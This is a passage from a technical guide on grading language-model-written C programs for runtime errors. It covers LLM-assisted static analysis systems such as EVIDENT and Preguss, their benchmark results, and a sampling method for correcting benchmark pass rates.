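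Language models regularly make this kind of mistake. In *ZeroFalse*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to judge security alerts from CodeQL, an analyzer that tracks untrusted data through a program. On alerts from seven open-source projects, the best model, GPT-5, dismissed about 9% of the real ones. Results also varied between data sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of 0.910 on a Java benchmark and 0.372 on the open-source projects.

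Wei, Zhang and Urban (2025) explain in *Hallucination-Resilient LLM-Driven Sound and Tunable Static Analysis* that tests can check code a model writes, but a grader has no general way to check such verdicts, because claims about all executions of a program are undecidable. They propose letting models make only decisions that affect precision. Their prototype analyzes a small functional language and asks a model which values to keep apart and which to merge. Any answer keeps the analysis sound, so a bad one can only make the result less precise.

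The same principle applies to grading C. A model can safely suggest failing inputs, because running the program shows whether they fail. It can also choose Eva's loop unrolling or `split` annotations, which can't hide an error, and write loop invariants, which WP has to prove. Letting the model write a harness is riskier, because Eva analyzes only the program the harness sets up and will miss an error if the harness leaves out the inputs that trigger it.

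### EVIDENT: a model builds the harness and Eva decides

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* presents EVIDENT, a system that deals with this risk by restricting and checking the harness. EVIDENT starts from another analyzer's warning about a kernel driver. Analyzing the whole kernel precisely would take too long, so a model selects a starting function near the flagged operation and writes the harness, a small C program that sets up the objects the function needs.

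The model may connect pointers and objects in any way, but it may not choose numeric values. Each numeric input must start with the full range of its C type. In the audio driver, a model might reasonably limit the input to between 0 and 16. Eva would then correctly find no error, because the harness would exclude the inputs that trigger the bug.

Three checks follow:

- The input-range check compares each input just after it is set with its value when the driver code starts. In one harness, the model had set an index correctly and then added `if (idx >= MAX) return 0;` before calling the driver, which removed the dangerous values.
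- The second check confirms that Eva reaches the flagged operation. One model built an object with the wrong layout, so Eva hit an invalid access early on and dropped the path. It raised no alarm at the flagged operation because it never got there.
- The third check looks for gaps in the route that the original analyzer reported. One harness left a function pointer null, so the driver took a fallback route. Eva reached the flagged operation but skipped part of the computation that led to it.

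If a check fails, the model gets the result and tries to repair the harness. If it can't, EVIDENT keeps the warning as unresolved.

Eva then analyzes the accepted harness at precision level 1, its second-lowest, for up to three minutes. If this run times out, EVIDENT tries again with a smaller context depth. Once a level 1 run finishes, Eva runs at level 11, the highest, for up to 15 minutes. If the level 11 run times out, EVIDENT keeps the level 1 result. EVIDENT removes the warning only if Eva rules out the reported error.

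The test used 200 warnings from Android drivers, 160 of them false alarms and 40 confirmed bugs. The main comparison was with two methods that let the model decide, BugLens (an earlier warning filter) and Codex (a general coding agent with access to the kernel source).

| Method | Model | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs removed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | GPT-5.5 | 102 | 0 |
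| EVIDENT | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 0 |
| EVIDENT | GLM-5.1 | 94 | 0 |
| EVIDENT | GPT-5.4 mini | 78 | 0 |
| BugLens | GPT-5.5 | 127 | 14 |
| BugLens | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 127 | 14 |
| BugLens | GLM-5.1 | 132 | 17 |
| BugLens | GPT-5.4 mini | 28 | 4 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | GPT-5.5 | 123 | 11 |

With GPT-5.5, BugLens classified 76.5% of the warnings correctly and EVIDENT 71.0%, because false alarms outnumber bugs four to one in this collection. If a grader keeps a false alarm, the pass rate is still a lower bound on the share of safe programs, but dismissing a real bug removes that guarantee.

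The weaker models differed mainly in how often they failed to produce a usable harness. GPT-5.4 mini left 44 false alarms unresolved, and GPT-5.5 left one. The three weaker models also left a total of six results for real bugs unresolved, each time because a harness failed a check and the model couldn't get it to pass.

Three variants with GPT-5.5 show which restrictions matter:

| Set-up | False alarms removed | Real bugs removed |
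|---|---|---|
| Model chooses input values, no checks | 116 | 9 |
| Full-range inputs, no checks | 99 | 1 |
| Full-range inputs and checks, but the model makes the final decision | 98 | 4 |
| Complete system | 102 | 0 |

The first variant lost nine bugs, eight of them because the model had made an input range too narrow. The second lost one, and applying the checks and repairs to its harnesses recovered it. In the third, the model saw Eva's results and overruled them. It lost four bugs, and in three of them it had misunderstood C's integer rules.

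The zero misses in the last row are encouraging, but with 40 bugs, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. All but one of the bugs came from the same detector, and the developers had debugged the checks on these same 200 warnings, although with harnesses from a different model. The checks also don't prove that a harness preserves every failing execution.

With GPT-5.5, 58 false alarms remained. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives these causes, some of which overlap:

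| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Eva was too imprecise, although the code contained the necessary check or relation | 22 |
| Models of called functions left out facts that the real functions guarantee | 21 |
| The harness skipped a caller that would have rejected the bad input | 9 |
| The harness built an object incorrectly | 4 |

In a few cases, including the one unresolved alarm, the two analyzers also disagreed about which operation a source line referred to.

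The last two causes in the table should matter less in a benchmark, because a grader who analyzes a complete program from a fixed harness doesn't skip any callers or need a model to build the inputs. Imprecision and vague function models would remain. With GPT-5.5, each warning costs about $0.50 and takes about ten minutes, most of it spent running Eva.

### Preguss: a model writes the contracts and WP decides

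When Eva can't clear an alarm at any setting, the next option is a proof with WP. WP needs contracts and loop invariants, and Preguss has a language model write them, using the list of possible runtime errors as a guide.

*Preguss*, a position paper (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), explains the idea with an absolute-value function. Eva warns that `-x` may overflow, because `x` could be the smallest `int`. A model can add the precondition `INT_MIN < x`, and WP then proves the function safe. Each caller must then satisfy the precondition. `abs(42)` does, but `abs(INT_MIN)` doesn't, so the alarm was real and WP has located the call that causes the overflow.

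Adding a precondition can also create a false alarm. In a second example, the function `id` returns its argument unchanged. One caller computes `1/id(1)`, and another calls `id(0)` and does nothing with the result. Eva falsely warns about the division. If the model adds the precondition `x != 0` to `id`, WP proves the division safe but flags the harmless call `id(0)`. The model should instead add a postcondition stating that `id` returns its argument.

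Preguss takes the possible errors one at a time, starting with the functions that call no others. For each error, the model may write preconditions and loop invariants for the function that contains the flagged operation, but only postconditions and loop invariants for the functions it calls. Preguss discards any invariant or postcondition that WP can't prove, but keeps the preconditions and checks them at each call. Unproved invariants can't be kept because an impossible one would let WP prove anything inside the loop. If an error is still open after two rounds, Preguss adds it to a list of hypotheses for a person to review.

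The program has no runtime errors if every hypothesis on the list is true and the original analyzer missed nothing. If nothing in the analyzed code calls a function, its precondition is also an assumption, because there is no call at which to check it. A grader should start the analysis from `main` in the harness, so that every other precondition gets checked.

*A Tale of 1001 LoC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests Preguss with Claude Sonnet 4 on 51 programs of about 17 lines each. Preguss proved 46 free of runtime errors in at least one of three attempts. AutoSpec, an earlier system, proved 17, or 22 when it also received the list of possible errors. Eva alone could prove all 51 programs safe, so the experiment used the much longer list from RTE, which flags every site, to give the systems something to prove. For short programs with a `main` function, a grader should therefore try Eva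 before generating contracts.

The larger programs give a better idea of what contracts can add:

| Program | Lines | Goals proved, on average | Time per run | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contiki (encryption module) | 544 | 94.7% | 66 minutes | $1.77 |
| X509-parser (certificate module) | 1,199 | 86.6% | 152 minutes | $3.84 |
| SAMCODE (spacecraft control) | 1,280 | 87.9% | 80 minutes | $2.36 |
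| Atomthreads (scheduler) | 1,451 | 78.1% | 808 minutes | $18.52 |

The goals are the possible errors plus the preconditions at each call. Preguss proved no program completely on its own. Experts finished the proofs of the first three by adding, correcting or removing contract clauses, and they made 81% to 89% fewer changes than there are clauses in a full set of contracts. This comparison is based on clauses, not hours, so the saving in time could be smaller.

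Three runs on Contiki proved 181, 174 and 162 of its 182 goals, so the result depends partly on random variation in the model's output. A grader can rerun the model and keep any complete proof, as long as every program gets the same number of attempts.

The hypotheses in SAMCODE included six real errors, which the developers confirmed. In one case, a function was supposed to fill an array from a hardware device, but returned 0 without filling it if the device reported an unexpected amount of data. The caller ignored the return value and read the array anyway. The model's postcondition stated that the array was filled only when the function returned 1, which led reviewers to the missing check.

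Preguss also caused some false alarms. One function only reads a constant array, but the model required the array to be writable, so the proof failed at the call. Other problems came from library functions, whose contracts people had to write, and from global variables, which Preguss leaves out of the code it shows the model. Linked lists were the main obstacle in Atomthreads, because their proofs need recursive definitions that Preguss isn't designed to produce. According to the position paper, functions that call each other in a cycle also break the bottom-up order, and function pointers can hide calls from the analysis.

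*SpecSyn* (2026), which presents a competing system, reran Preguss. SpecSyn did about as well as Preguss on runtime errors in three of these programs, without treating such errors specially. On other real programs, Preguss proved only 10% to 25% of the conditions, which *SpecSyn* attributes to Preguss's narrow focus on runtime errors. That weakness matters less to a grader who wants to check only runtime errors.

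EVIDENT and Preguss help a grader clear false alarms, but the grader still needs a failing input to establish that a remaining alarm is real.

### Correcting the pass rate with a sample

False alarms lower the pass rate q below the true share of safe programs s, and they can reverse the ranking of two models. To correct for this, the grader takes a random sample of a model's failed programs and settles each one. Let r be the share of the sample that turns out to be safe. Every program that passed is safe because the analyzer is sound, and about a fraction r of the others are safe too. The estimate is:

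s = q + (1 − q)r

The invented model A from earlier had a pass rate of 48%, although 80% of its 400 programs were safe. Of its 208 failed programs, 128 were safe, so a random sample of 100 failures would typically contain about 62 safe ones. The corrected score would then be 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.62, or about 80%.

For a sample of m programs, the standard error is:

(1 − q) × √(r(1 − r)/m)

The standard error here is 0.52 × √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or about 2.5 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 75% to 85%. If the 400 programs are treated as a sample of everything the model might write, q is also uncertain, and the standard error rises to about 2.7 points.

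The analyzer passes 221 of model B's 400 programs, or 55%, but 65% are safe. A random sample of 100 of the failed programs would contain about 22 safe ones, which would give an estimate of 65% safe with a standard error of 1.9 points. The correction puts model A back in front by 15 points, give or take about 6.

Each model needs its own sample, because using the same r for every model changes their scores but not their order. The formula can also be written as r + (1 − r)q, which rises with q for any r below 100%. For example, if the grader settled only model A's failures and used r = 62% for both models, model B would get 83% and still rank first.

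How the sampled alarms are judged matters as much as how many are sampled. Suppose a grader used a language model to judge them, and it made mistakes at the same rates as BugLens with GPT-5.5, which dismissed 79% of false alarms and 35% of real bugs. Model A would still get its correct score of 80%, because the two kinds of mistake happen to cancel out. Model B would get 75% instead of 65%, which would cut model A's lead from 15 points to 5. A larger sample would not help, since the mistakes don't average out.

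The formula also shows why tuning the analyzer first helps. If finer settings raised model A's pass rate from 48% to 68%, the share of its programs in doubt would fall to 32%. The grader would need to settle about 40 programs instead of 100 for the same standard error of 2.5 points.

### Programs that nobody can settle

Some sampled programs will have neither a failing input nor a proof. Leaving them out of r would assume that they are safe as often as the settled ones, and there's little reason to expect this, because the undecided programs are the difficult ones. It is more cautious to calculate the score twice, once counting them all as unsafe and once counting them all as safe.

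Suppose the sample of 100 programs from model A has 55 with a proof, 30 with a failing input and 15 undecided. Then r is between 55% and 70%, and the share of safe programs is between 77% and 84%. If model B's sample has 15 proofs, 70 failing inputs and 15 undecided programs, its share of safe programs is between 62% and 69%. Even in its worst case, model A leads by about 8 points, with a standard error of 3.3, so the ranking holds.

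The width of the range is (1 − q) times the undecided share, or about 8 points for model A. Sampling 1,000 programs would shrink the standard error but leave this width unchanged. The grader can narrow the range only by deciding more of the difficult programs. If the two ranges overlap, the result does not show which model writes safe code more often.

Proofs of safety raise the lower bound on the score, and failing inputs reduce the upper bound. A grader who uses only an automatic prover therefore gets a valid but weak lower bound. EVIDENT cleared 64% of false alarms. If a system cleared the same share of model A's safe programs in the sample, the lower bound would rise from 48% to about 69%.

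### A procedure for a benchmark

The steps below assume that two models each write four programs for each of 100 tasks, or 800 programs in all. The estimates of people's time assume half an hour per item.

1. Prepare each task before any submission arrives. Write the harness, input ranges, stubs and tests from the task description, and fix the tool version, the sequence of precision settings and the minimum coverage. This takes about 50 hours of a person's time.
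2. Run every program on the tests with runtime checks switched on. A program that fails a check on an allowed input is unsafe and needs no further work. This should take a few hours of computing at most.
3. Run the analyzer on the remaining programs, with the settings in order, until a run is clean or the time limit is reached. A program passes if a run completes without an alarm and covers enough of the code. With a limit of ten minutes per program, this takes at most 133 hours of computing, and the programs can run in parallel.
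4. For each model, draw 100 programs at random from those that neither passed nor failed a runtime check. Include programs that timed out or had low coverage. Drawing the sample costs nothing, but the grader must not replace a difficult program with an easier one.
5. Let the machines try first. A model proposes inputs that might fail, tuning annotations and loop invariants, while the harness stays fixed, and E-ACSL, Eva and WP decide. If each program costs about as much as a warning did in EVIDENT, 200 programs need $100 and 33 hours of computing. Programs with several unrelated alarms will cost more.
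6. Give the rest to a person who doesn't know which model wrote each program. The person must produce a failing input or a proof within a fixed time, or mark the program as undecided. EVIDENT left about half of its warnings for inspection, and if the same happened here, 100 programs would take 50 hours.
7. Calculate the scores and publish the pass rate, the corrected estimate, its standard error and the range for undecided programs. Publish the failing inputs and proofs as well, so that others can rerun them.

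With step 2, the estimate becomes s = q + (1 − q − k)r, where k is the share of programs that failed a runtime check and r now comes from the programs still in doubt. If the tests expose half of model A's unsafe programs, k is 10%, and the same sample of 100 gives a standard error of 1.8 points instead of 2.5.

The whole procedure takes about 100 person-hours for two models. Reviewing every program with an alarm, 208 from model A and 179 from model B, would take almost 200 hours on top of the preparation. The procedure saves more time on a larger benchmark, because the sample stays at 100 programs per model. A third model would add about 25 hours, since the task preparation is already done.
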